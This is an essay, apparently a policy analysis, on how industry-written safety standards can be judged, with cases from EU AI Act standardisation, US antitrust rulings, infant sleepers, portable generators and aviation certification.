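The first AI Act standard to take legal effect covers quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17. That article requires written procedures on matters such as design control, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how often a system may fail.

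The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, and EN 18286 creates no presumption for the subjects it does not cover. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The drafters also have to deal with a gap in the Act, which requires the risk remaining after a provider's safeguards to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk that is.

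The delay to the standards also helped change the law. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In May 2026, the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* says this was partly because the standards were missing and partly because some governments were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

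Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying the standards on purpose. They offered little evidence, and companies that want to sell in Europe have reasons to want the standards finished. But the postponement freed stand-alone systems from the duties for another 16 months. A company that wanted weak rules had little to fear from deadlock, just as the member who wanted 10 hours had little to fear when failure to agree meant zero.

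### The transparency complaint

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new policy. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

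The European Commission replied that it didn't have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured appropriate representation, but it can't see who employs the experts.

The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes aren't law. In 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads that ruling as covering a standard only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and says earlier disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that expert-group members must declare they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is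 a good reason not to copy the rule, but publishing the name of an engineer's employer wouldn't exclude anyone.

Anjinho wasn't satisfied either. She welcomed the detailed reply in a letter dated 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), but wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies. In November she asked the Commission for more transparency in the work on AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force an institution to act,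 and the first standard already had legal effect by November.

### Two cases of abuse

Two US Supreme Court cases show how firms can deliberately abuse the same sources of influence.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a safety code for boilers that most American states had adopted as law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small rival, Hydrolevel, developed one with a time delay and won an important customer in 1971. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would comply.

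ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. He warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. ASME sent his answer on its own letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, whether or not it had approved of their conduct or gained from it. The scheme needed only the power to interpret the code, not a vote or a change to its text. An assessment of a committee should therefore also cover who answers questions about its standards.

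*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt. In 1980, a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had the approval of one of the association's expert panels and needed a majority at the annual meeting. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube alone recruited 155 of them, including employees from unrelated divisions and a sales director's wife. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

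The association's board found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. The companies raised a legitimate safety concern, that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, but few of their recruits had the documents needed to follow the debate. The Court refused to treat the packed vote as lobbying immune from antitrust law.

In both disputes, the abuse made a standard too hostile to a rival's product, and the case reached the courts because the rival lost sales and could sue. If a committee instead makes a standard too weak, every firm on it may be content, and the people at risk may never learn that a stricter draft existed.

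### Could anyone else write it?

Defenders of the present system cite the companies' expertise, and the European Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards. Mueller and Yoo judge the system by whether a government would do better. Natalia Giorgi, who represents trade unions in European standards work, partly agrees with the defenders. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that legislation would be even more complex if it had to settle every technical detail, but that private organizations shouldn't decide questions of fundamental rights.

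Outside experts are scarce, partly for lack of funding. EU funding allows the consumer organization ANEC to have experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The Commission also reviewed every draft with about a dozen of its own officials. Public bodies may have enough people to recognise a bad standard even if they have too few to write these standards themselves.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, would divide the work between the standards organizations and the Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The standards organizations would keep texts whose main aim is to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the drafting of "common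 specifications" where providers' interests conflict directly with those of other people, or where the need for protection is politically contested. Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's standards in this second group.

Yeung and Shaw's principle is sound, but technical and political questions are hard to separate. A single clause may have to cover both how to measure a hiring tool's error rate for disabled applicants, which is a technical question, and how large an error the law should tolerate, which is a political one. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria for choosing between the two tracks. The Commission would also need engineers, many of whom work for the companies it would be regulating. Its main advantage would be that it could run the process in public and take responsibility for the result.

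### Which safeguards work

American rules limit any interest group to one third of the seats on a safety committee, which is a useful benchmark. By the campaigners' count, company employees alone would exceed that limit in JTC 21. The committee might still comply, because American committees often count producers and business users separately. A limit also requires a record of who employs each member, which the Commission doesn't have. The limit should apply to employers as well as people, or one company could fill seats through seven countries.

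A limit on committee seats would not have prevented the vote in *Allied Tube*, which took place at a general meeting after experts had approved the proposal. The association could have guarded against such a vote by barring new members from voting for their first few months.

Funding seats for public-interest groups has increased their participation. The Commission's evaluation of the European system found that EU funding mostly covers the costs of the four organizations it supports, and that they now do more technical work. They still struggle to influence international standards, and they have no vote on the final text. Dornier thought that nobody could tell whether wider participation in AI standards had made a difference until the voting results were known.

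Opening drafts to the public helps most when it happens early, because by the time a European draft goes out for comment, the drafters have chosen its structure and definitions. In autumn 2024, Hallensleben took what he called the "highly unusual" step of publishing a dashboard of JTC 21's unfinished work. Corporate Europe Observatory learned from it how many of the drafts closely resembled international standards. The dashboard's list of titles and sources showed outsiders which drafts to examine without revealing what any member had said.

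The best evidence supports giving a public body the power to reject a standard. The Commission made companies responsible for risks to people as well as to themselves by refusing ISO/IEC 42001. It did not write the replacement itself, though the dispute caused a delay of more than a year.

The Commission's power to replace a text remains largely untested for AI. The AI Act allows it to issue common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. In October it proposed new rules for all European standards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the rules would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications, and strengthen the duties on participation and transparency. Eunews' *Technical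 standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could send some requests to bodies other than the three recognised European organizations. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the plan. For the fallback to work like the 60 hours in the invented example, the Commission would need its own text ready before the committee's deadline. If it started writing only after the committee had failed, members who preferred delay would still gain by blocking.

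## How to tell whether a consensus standard sets a real floor

A public body with the power to reject a weak standard still has to recognise one. Buyers, insurers and judges face the same difficulty, and few of them can find out what the committee's members said to one another. They can read the published text, though, and compare it with the products on sale and with records of injuries. Four questions make that comparison easier:

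1. Does any product on sale fail the standard? If every maker already complied on the day the committee published it, the standard only describes what the industry was doing anyway. It might still stop a careless newcomer.
2. Does it name a measurable result? An outsider should be able to buy the product, test it and get a clear answer.
3. Does it cover the ways people have been hurt? A standard for a heater may have twenty clauses on its electrical parts and none on the fumes that kill people.
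4. Does the committee revise it after harm, and how fast? The clock should start at the first serious warning and stop when the relevant clause changes. New editions that leave that clause alone don't count.

The first question should be about the products on sale when the committee wrote the standard, because nearly everything on sale will pass once the standard has worked for some years. A standard can also exclude products for bad reasons. The boiler-code ruling against Hydrolevel and the vote against plastic conduit both kept out products that threatened a rival's sales. The products that fail should therefore be the ones that hurt people.

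### Private standards are not always weaker

Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, tested the common assumption that private standards are laxer than government rules. He studied four hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written a standard. The agencies were the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

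Nobody had good enough data to compare costs and benefits precisely, so Cheit looked only for clear mistakes. He counted a standard as reasonable if credible evidence showed that its benefits were more than trivial and roughly justified its costs.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | Reasonable (Underwriters Laboratories) | Too strict (CPSC) |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable (American Gas Association) | Reasonable (CPSC) |
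| Explosions in grain elevators | Too lax (National Fire Protection Association) | Reasonable (OSHA) |
| Fires aboard aircraft | Too strict (National Fire Protection Association) | Too strict (FAA) |

Only one of the four private standards was too lax. The same organization wrote both the laxest and the strictest of the four, so who wrote a standard is a poor guide to how strict it is.

The grain elevator standard barely dealt with grain dust, the most serious problem. The committee also refused to apply it to existing elevators, so no elevator already operating could fail it. In Cheit's view, this practically gutted the standard. Committee members seemed resigned to the idea that few precautions would reduce the number of explosions, and they didn't tighten the text even when they knew OSHA was preparing its own rule.

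The aircraft standard, by contrast, was too strict. It required more fire extinguishers and crew training than the FAA did, and Cheit thought the benefit was minuscule. The committee never explicitly discussed the cost, and association officials privately admitted to him that they couldn't defend the standard economically.

Cheit's account of how private committees make decisions helps explain this variety. They almost never compare costs and benefits formally. They leave cheap requirements to the engineers, who tend to add protection whether or not anyone has been hurt. Expensive requirements go through a political process in which the makers have more influence. A standard can therefore be long and demanding in places but still weak on the most important hazards. The woodstove standard, for example, was probably too strict about glass doors and too lax about metal grates. It also left out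 creosote, the flammable tar that wood smoke deposits in chimneys. A reader short of time can start with the clauses that would cost makers the most, and then look for a hazard that would be expensive to address and has no clause.

Private committees also tended to avoid dealing with consumer misuse and unproven safety technology, both of which government agencies took on. Cheit thought fear of lawsuits explained much of this reluctance. But he found private bodies better at keeping standards up to date. They usually started earlier and revised their standards over time, whereas agencies tended to act once, after a disaster, and then leave the rule unchanged.

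The threat of regulation improved two of the private standards. After the CPSC proposed a labelling rule for woodstoves, the proportion of stoves certified to the private standard rose dramatically. The American Gas Association's standard for space heaters became strict enough to drive a small porcelain bathroom heater off the market, and Cheit credits the government with those changes. The heater is the sort of evidence needed to answer the first question, because people were buying it and it could no longer pass.

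Four pairs are too few to show how often private standards are too weak. Cheit also chose hazards that had attracted an agency's attention, and private committees may behave differently when no regulator is interested. His study does show that industry authorship alone is not a good reason to reject a standard.

### A limit that matched the product

In October 2009 the toy company Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, which held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. Pediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on a firm surface. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), the company had no research, its own or anyone else's, to show that babies could safely sleep at an angle. Its internal safety committee had asked for such research three times before the launch.

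In 2010 the CPSC proposed a rule that would have limited the slope of infant beds to 5 degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would ban its product, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the rule. It told the company that a separate ASTM International standard should cover them. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote that standard. House staff noted that ASTM's bylaws let manufacturers' employees fill up to half the seats on such a committee, while ANSI's rules traditionally limit any one interest to a third. Consultants and testing laboratories that depend on the manufacturers for business didn't count towards the half.

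ASTM published the standard, F3118, in May 2015. It allowed a maximum angle of 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. ASTM had no written explanation for the number. CPSC officials told the House investigators that the committee had started from the 45 degrees allowed for car seats and subtracted a "safety factor". But the starting angle wasn't safe for sleep. A 2006 study in the *British Medical Journal* had warned that babies who slept in car seats could develop life-threatening breathing problems.

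CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021) points out that the standard for bassinets, which serve the same purpose, is stricter, allowing an incline of no more than 10 degrees. Makers of inclined sleepers were allowed another 20 degrees because ASTM and the agency agreed to treat their product as a separate category. Anyone assessing a standard for a new kind of product should therefore ask which existing standard would otherwise have applied, and whether the product would have met it.

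By 2017 the CPSC had reports of 657 incidents involving inclined sleepers, including 14 deaths. It concluded that F3118 dealt with the main hazards in those reports and proposed to make the standard federal law, with one small change to a definition. Its staff then received 451 new reports, 59 of them about deaths. A death report means that a baby died in one of these products, but the slope may not have been the cause.

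The CPSC hired Erin Mannen, a mechanical engineer who specialises in biomechanics, to test babies in inclined products. She found the products unsafe for sleep. House investigators found that neither the agency nor any manufacturer had done such research in nearly ten years of sales. Fisher-Price recalled the Rock 'n Play in April 2019, after selling 4.7 million of them. Days earlier, it had learned that the testing organization Consumer Reports was about to publish death figures that the agency had released to it by mistake.

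The 2021 federal rule kept the ASTM text as its base but cut the maximum angle to 10 degrees. Congress went further and banned the sale of any sleeper steeper than 10 degrees, whatever its date of manufacture, from 12 November 2022 (CPSC, *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants*, 2023).

F3118 did well on the second question because a parent could have checked a product's angle with a protractor. Its record on the fourth is weaker than the number of updates suggests, since ASTM updated the standard four times in 2016 and 2017 but kept the 30-degree limit. It failed on the first and third because the committee had set the limit to fit the best-known product on the market, and the limit permitted the feature that pediatricians had warned about.

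A Fisher-Price spokesperson told Good Morning America that the sleeper had met or exceeded every applicable standard and that the CPSC itself had proposed to adopt the 30-degree limit in 2017. This is a fair criticism of the agency, whose officials had attended the committee's meetings from about 2011, read the same incident reports and reached the same conclusion as the makers. Comparing a standard with injury reports works only if somebody has found out what caused the injuries. If nobody has, it is safer to assume that a feature doctors advise against is a hazard until tests show otherwise.

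### Two standards for one poison

A portable generator gives off carbon monoxide, a gas people can't see or smell, at hundreds of times the rate of a car. Most owners buy one for power cuts, and some run it in a basement or garage. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) counts at least 1,332 resulting deaths from 2004 to 2021.

The industry had plenty of warning. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) drafted a generator standard, UL 2201, in the early 2000s. In May 2003, staff at the CPSC (2003) told UL that the draft didn't deal adequately with carbon monoxide, which had killed 179 people in generator incidents from 1990 to 2002. CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* lists requirements from an earlier version of UL 2201, including rainproof enclosures, weather-protected sockets and devices that cut off the current after a fault. These protect people from electric shock, and rainproofing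 might persuade some owners to leave the machine outside, but none reduces the amount of carbon monoxide it emits. Running a generator indoors is misuse, so the omission fits Cheit's observation about what private committees avoid.

In November 2016 the CPSC proposed its own limits, which would have cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest. UL added carbon monoxide requirements to UL 2201 less than fourteen months later, in January 2018, and the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association published a rival standard, PGMA G300, three months after that. Before the proposed rule, nearly fifteen years had passed since the staff's letter without such requirements. Part of that delay was the time engineers needed to develop the technology, but the timing still suggests that the committees responded faster to a regulator than to the deaths.

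Both standards require the generator to shut off when carbon monoxide builds up around it. UL 2201 also limits how much carbon monoxide the engine may produce. CPSC staff (2022) compared the standards by taking 511 deaths from the agency's files and calculating what would have happened if the generators had met each one.

| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Automatic shut-off and low emissions | Automatic shut-off |
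| Deaths averted | Nearly 100% | Nearly 87% |
| Survivors who would need a hospital stay | 3 | 55 |
| Survivors who would need treatment but no stay | 22 | 34 |
| Generators on sale that complied | Very few | More, but not most |

Under PGMA G300, close to 70 of the 511 people would still have died, because switching off the engine doesn't clear the air. People in the building keep breathing the gas that has already collected, and the amount in their blood keeps rising. In the vast majority of tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that amount peaked hours after the generator had stopped. An engine with low emissions leaves less gas in the building.

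These figures come from a model. UL Standards & Engagement, which belongs to the organization behind UL 2201 and so has an interest in the result, says staff ran about 140,000 simulations with 37 house designs and three detached garages, varying the weather and the generator's size and position. The simulations can't measure how well a sensor works after five years in a damp shed. Still, the comparison between the two standards is probably sound, because both depend on a sensor and only one has a second safeguard. In April 2022 CPSC staff also wrote about a fatal incident involving a generator certified to PGMA G300.

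The number of lives a standard saves depends on how many generators meet it as well as how strict it is, and few met the stricter standard, UL 2201. Suppose that 60% of the generators in use met PGMA G300 and that people at risk were as likely as anyone else to own a compliant one. PGMA G300 would then prevent about 52% of deaths (87% of 60%). If only 20% met UL 2201 instead, it would prevent about 20%. More than half of all generators would have to meet UL 2201 for it to save as many lives as the weaker standard. Makers can use this to argue for a standard they are willing to follow, but it also supports making the stricter one compulsory.

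Under American law, if an industry has adopted a voluntary standard for a hazard, the CPSC can impose its own rule only after finding that the voluntary one won't reduce the risk adequately or that too few products will comply. A generator maker that fears a costly rule therefore has a reason to help write a cheaper standard and then follow it. Low compliance with PGMA G300 made the agency's case for its own rule easier, because if nearly every maker had adopted the standard, the agency would have had to argue that preventing 87% of deaths was inadequate.

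In April 2023 the CPSC proposed a rule that combined automatic shut-off with emission limits like those in UL 2201. It estimated that the rule would prevent about 72 deaths a year and bring about $273 in benefits per generator sold, or more than $7 for every $1 of cost. That puts the cost of the added protection below $40 per generator. The technology that could have prevented deaths from 2003 onwards was therefore not expensive, at least by the time the agency made this estimate.

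Consumer Reports (2023) called the two standards a step forward but noted that deaths hadn't fallen substantially. Deaths averaged 85 a year from 2017 to 2019, almost 15% above the average for the whole 18 years. This is good evidence that the hazard remained serious, but it doesn't tell us much about the 2018 requirements, because the last year with complete figures came only a year after both standards appeared, when most households would still have owned older machines. The simulations are more useful for judging the standards themselves, and the market survey is more useful for judging how far manufacturers followed them.

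### When makers declare their own compliance

A good standard protects people only if products meet it. Light-sport aircraft, which are small planes that typically have two seats, show how hard this can be to check. The FAA certifies the design of an airliner, but for light-sport aircraft it accepts ASTM standards instead, and the manufacturer signs a statement that the plane meets them. The FAA's *Consensus Standards, Light-Sport Aircraft* (2005) explains that the agency joined the ASTM committee rather than write airworthiness rules itself, and that it reviewed fifteen of the committee's standards against its own regulations before accepting them.

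Between September 2008 and March 2009, an FAA team visited 30 American facilities belonging to manufacturers and distributors. FAA (2010) reported that most of them couldn't fully demonstrate their ability to comply with certain standards. Some manufacturers lacked ordinary quality controls, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors who assembled or inspected planes seldom used the manufacturer's procedures or records. The team concluded that the FAA should reconsider relying solely on manufacturers' statements when it issued airworthiness certificates.

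The standards were part of the problem because they didn't require distributors to document how they assembled a plane. A distributor could follow them and still leave no record to check. The team recommended adding such a requirement. It also found that the industry had no way to tell manufacturers how to comply, and that some FAA-appointed inspectors didn't know the standards well enough.

A maker that can't prove compliance may still build a safe plane. Randy Babbitt, then head of the FAA, said in July 2009 that accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were in line with those in the rest of general aviation, according to FlightGlobal. AVweb reported that Dan Johnson, chairman of the manufacturers' association, called the FAA's findings "tough love" and said top officials had repeatedly expressed general satisfaction with the industry's safety record.

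Accident rates can't establish whether a standard sets a real floor, because many accidents depend on the pilot and a rate for the whole category can hide one bad design. The FAA carried out a special review of the Zodiac CH 601XL after several of these planes suffered structural failures in flight. A buyer who relied on the category's average record would have had no warning about that model. For rare failures like these, a buyer can learn more from an inspection of the design and the factory than from a few years of accident figures.

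According to Flying's *FAA Challenges Whether All LSA Builders Meet Standards*, the FAA lacked the authority to police the manufacturers in 2010, so its findings were only advice. The committee still revised some standards after comments from the FAA and federal accident investigators. ASTM International's *ASTM Light Sport Aircraft Standards for Pilot’s Operating Handbooks* describes changes meant to give pilots accurate airspeed data, and quotes an industry member who said they proved that the consensus process could respond rapidly. Proving that would require both the date of the revision and the date somebody first reported the fault.

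The arrangement has since grown. The FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft* lists new ASTM standards that the agency accepts as means of compliance for aircraft certified from 24 July 2026. They cover ordinary aeroplanes, gliders, gyroplanes, and vertical-takeoff aircraft, including multicopters. The process still includes a signed statement from the maker. Makers can get more wrong with more complicated aircraft, so the weaknesses the FAA's team found in 2010 would matter more now if they persist.

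### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that companies adopt for AI, does less well on the same questions. It certifies companies rather than AI models, so no model on sale can fail it the way a sleeper can fail a 10-degree limit on its incline.

The standard doesn't set a measurable result that a model must meet either, so two developers could both be certified while accepting very different levels of danger. One might refuse to release a model that gives harmful medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers, while the other accepts 1 in 100. An auditor could confirm that both had identified the risk, decided how to treat it and written the decision down, without learning which model was safer.

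On the third question, the standard defines risk as risk to the organization, so it gives little weight to harm to outsiders. A careful company can consider outsiders anyway, but then its own policy protects them and the certificate adds nothing. The European dispute over that definition is also relevant to the fourth question because, by one expert's account, the international committee hadn't questioned the definition before the dispute.

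A certificate is still useful as evidence that a company follows its procedures, and light-sport aircraft show why this matters. Their makers had technical standards to meet, but many kept such poor records that FAA inspectors couldn't tell whether the planes met them. A floor needs agreed limits as well as good records, and AI developers with good records may have no such limits to meet. A company that already keeps reliable test records could quickly show that it complies with a numerical limit if somebody set one.

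The certificate leaves open which AI systems the audit covered, what tests the supplier ran on them, how much risk the supplier decided to accept, and who would bear that risk, so a customer who is offered the certificate should ask about each. If the supplier can't answer, the customer has learned little from the certificate beyond the state of the supplier's paperwork.

### Which features made the difference

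A standard must be precise and frequently revised, but neither quality separated the good standards from the bad. The sleeper standard, one of the bad ones, set an exact 30-degree limit, and ASTM updated it four times in two years. A committee can provide precision and frequent revision without burdening its members, so they are weak evidence that a standard sets a real floor.

The source of the requirement mattered more. The committee for inclined sleepers started with a product and chose a limit that it met, whereas the low-emission requirement in UL 2201 was based on the hazard, and few of the generators on sale could meet it. An assessor can often tell the two kinds of requirement apart by asking for the written reason behind the most important number in the standard. ASTM had no such reason for its 30-degree limit on inclined sleepers. A committee that can't point to a test, an injury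 study or a calculation has probably negotiated the number or copied it from a product.

Outside pressure also helped. The generator and space heater standards became stricter once the CPSC was ready to write its own rules. But pressure doesn't always work. The grain elevator committee knew a federal rule was coming and changed little. Pressure isn't always needed either, because the engineers who wrote the aircraft fire standard went further than the FAA without prompting. Their case also suggests that committees find it easier to be strict when they never discuss who will pay.

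The most useful outsider has its own evidence, so a regulator that wants to judge an industry's standard needs a budget for experiments as well as a seat on the committee. CPSC staff followed the development of the sleeper standard from the start, and the agency had the power to adopt something stricter, but for years it had only the makers' reasoning and a file of incident reports. It changed its position after it paid for independent tests. For generators, it had commissioned a low-emission prototype and comparative tests years before it proposed a rule, so it could show that a stricter limit was possible and worthwhile.

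## How aviation holds every maker to one high threshold

The FAA sets the safety threshold for airliners itself, lets industry write most of the methods for meeting it, and approves each design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Light-sport aircraft, whose makers sign their own statements of compliance, are an exception. Airliners have a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities after two crashes of that aircraft, still reported only one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

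### The worse the effect, the rarer the failure

The American rule for airliner systems is 14 CFR 25.1309. A maker must work out how its systems could fail, separately and in combination, and classify each failure condition by its effect on the plane and on people. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The current rule, from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), expresses this in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) assigns numbers to them.

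| Class | Typical effect | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in 1 billion |

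The guidance is only one accepted means of compliance, and its numbers are approximate, so a catastrophic failure with a calculated rate of three in a billion can still pass. But the rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. With very few exceptions, the designer has to assume that any one part will fail and make sure the plane survives.

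### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which they began in the 1960s. FAA guidance sets out their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the plane's systems. Such faults should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
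3. Adding up every possible fault to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that a plane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the starting point by comparing it with a human life. Someone who spent a hundred years in the air, or about 876,000 hours, would expect a little under one fatal accident.

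The derivation of this limit is less exact than it looks. Regulators started from an estimate of how often planes crashed at the time, rather than from an acceptable crash rate, and assumed that a plane has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A plane with 300 such conditions, each just within the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA keeps the limit because planes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says the numbers aren't its goals for accident rates.

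### What the number can and can't prove

Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Even a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying ten hours a day would need 274 years. So makers have to calculate a plane's failure rate from the reliability of its parts, and the calculation works only if the parts fail independently.

Suppose a plane has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and needs at least one of them. If the crew checks both before a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. Now suppose the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics inspect it only every 1,000 hours. On average, there is a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main computer fails, so the plane would lose both about 50 times in a billion hours. If a single software fault could also disable both computers once in 10 million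 hours, the rate would be higher, and a third identical computer wouldn't protect against that fault.

The 2024 rule partly covers hidden failures like the one in the backup. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the maker must show that the chance of the hidden failure already being present is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that adding further protection would be impractical.

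Design mistakes are harder to fit into the calculation. Software doesn't wear out, and a wrong instruction in it is there on every flight. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it looks for evidence of careful development instead, with more checking where a fault would do more harm. It also considers it impractical to calculate the odds of a crew mistake. If pilots can be expected to recognise the problem and the response isn't too much work, the analysis can assume that they respond correctly. The calculation leaves out sabotage.

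The FAA treats a low calculated probability of failure as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. If experience shows that a failure calculated to be one in a billion can happen, the maker can't rely on the calculation. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA couldn't define realistic scenarios from which to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

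### Industry writes the methods

Private organizations write much of the detail. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, comes from RTCA, a non-profit whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754B, which covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. The FAA recognises both series as acceptable methods and, in its guidance, asks makers to use the latest edition.

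DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that can't affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D, for minor failures, has 26. Industry decides what careful development involves, but the public rule on severity determines how much of it a system needs. An industry committee can't reduce the work required by declaring more crashes acceptable, but a maker could greatly reduce its own work by persuading the regulator that a failure was less serious than it was.

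Industry also advises on the rule. The FAA asked its rulemaking advisory committee, which includes manufacturers and airlines, to review section 25.1309 together with the European equivalent. A working group finished its recommendations on hidden failures and related problems in May 2010. Europe adopted them in January 2020 and the United States in August 2024. Until then, American rules allowed the FAA to certify a plane in which a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophe, but makers already scheduled inspections for such failures, and the FAA attached special conditions to individual designs.

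Almost all the organizations that commented on the American proposal wanted it closer to Europe's rule. A maker that sells in both markets has to satisfy both regulators, so it benefits from a common rule, even a strict one. Unlike sellers of a purely domestic product, aviation companies therefore have this reason to support a high minimum standard.

### Learning before the next crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can't write rules, so it can criticise a certificate without criticising its own work. Congress has also barred litigants from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep investigations into causes separate from disputes over compensation.

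The weakness is that the NTSB can recommend changes but not require them. In 1999, after investigating a 737 crash near Pittsburgh, it asked the FAA to ensure that future airliners had reliable backup for the rudder controls. The FAA lists that recommendation among those its 2024 rule addresses, 25 years later. It acted much faster on the known problem in the 737 itself, ordering a redesigned rudder system in 2002.

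Most dangerous mistakes don't end in a crash, and investigators would never hear of them if people feared punishment for reporting them. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents.

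Airlines also share safety data. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government organizations formed in 1997. Its members decided early on that airlines would share this data and wouldn't compete on safety. Analysts study recordings from ordinary flights as well as crashes, so they can spot a pattern of planes approaching a runway too fast or poorly aligned before one has an accident.

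According to the FAA, the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the team's target of 80%. The team can't take credit for all of it, because airlines were also replacing old planes with safer ones, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the figure a lot. Still, the team set its target in advance and its members adopted specific measures to meet it, so this is better evidence than a safety record that someone explains afterwards.

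Data help only if somebody has to act on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that existing records showed 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The helicopter route had stayed open despite this evidence of danger.

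### Do airlines compete on safety?

Higgins asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise that it was safer than its rivals. Aircraft makers are cautious about this too. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Gupta's (2020) summary of Will Hunt's study of aviation and competitive pressure, describes an Airbus advertisement that implied its planes were safer than Boeing's. Airbus retracted it after many airlines objected.

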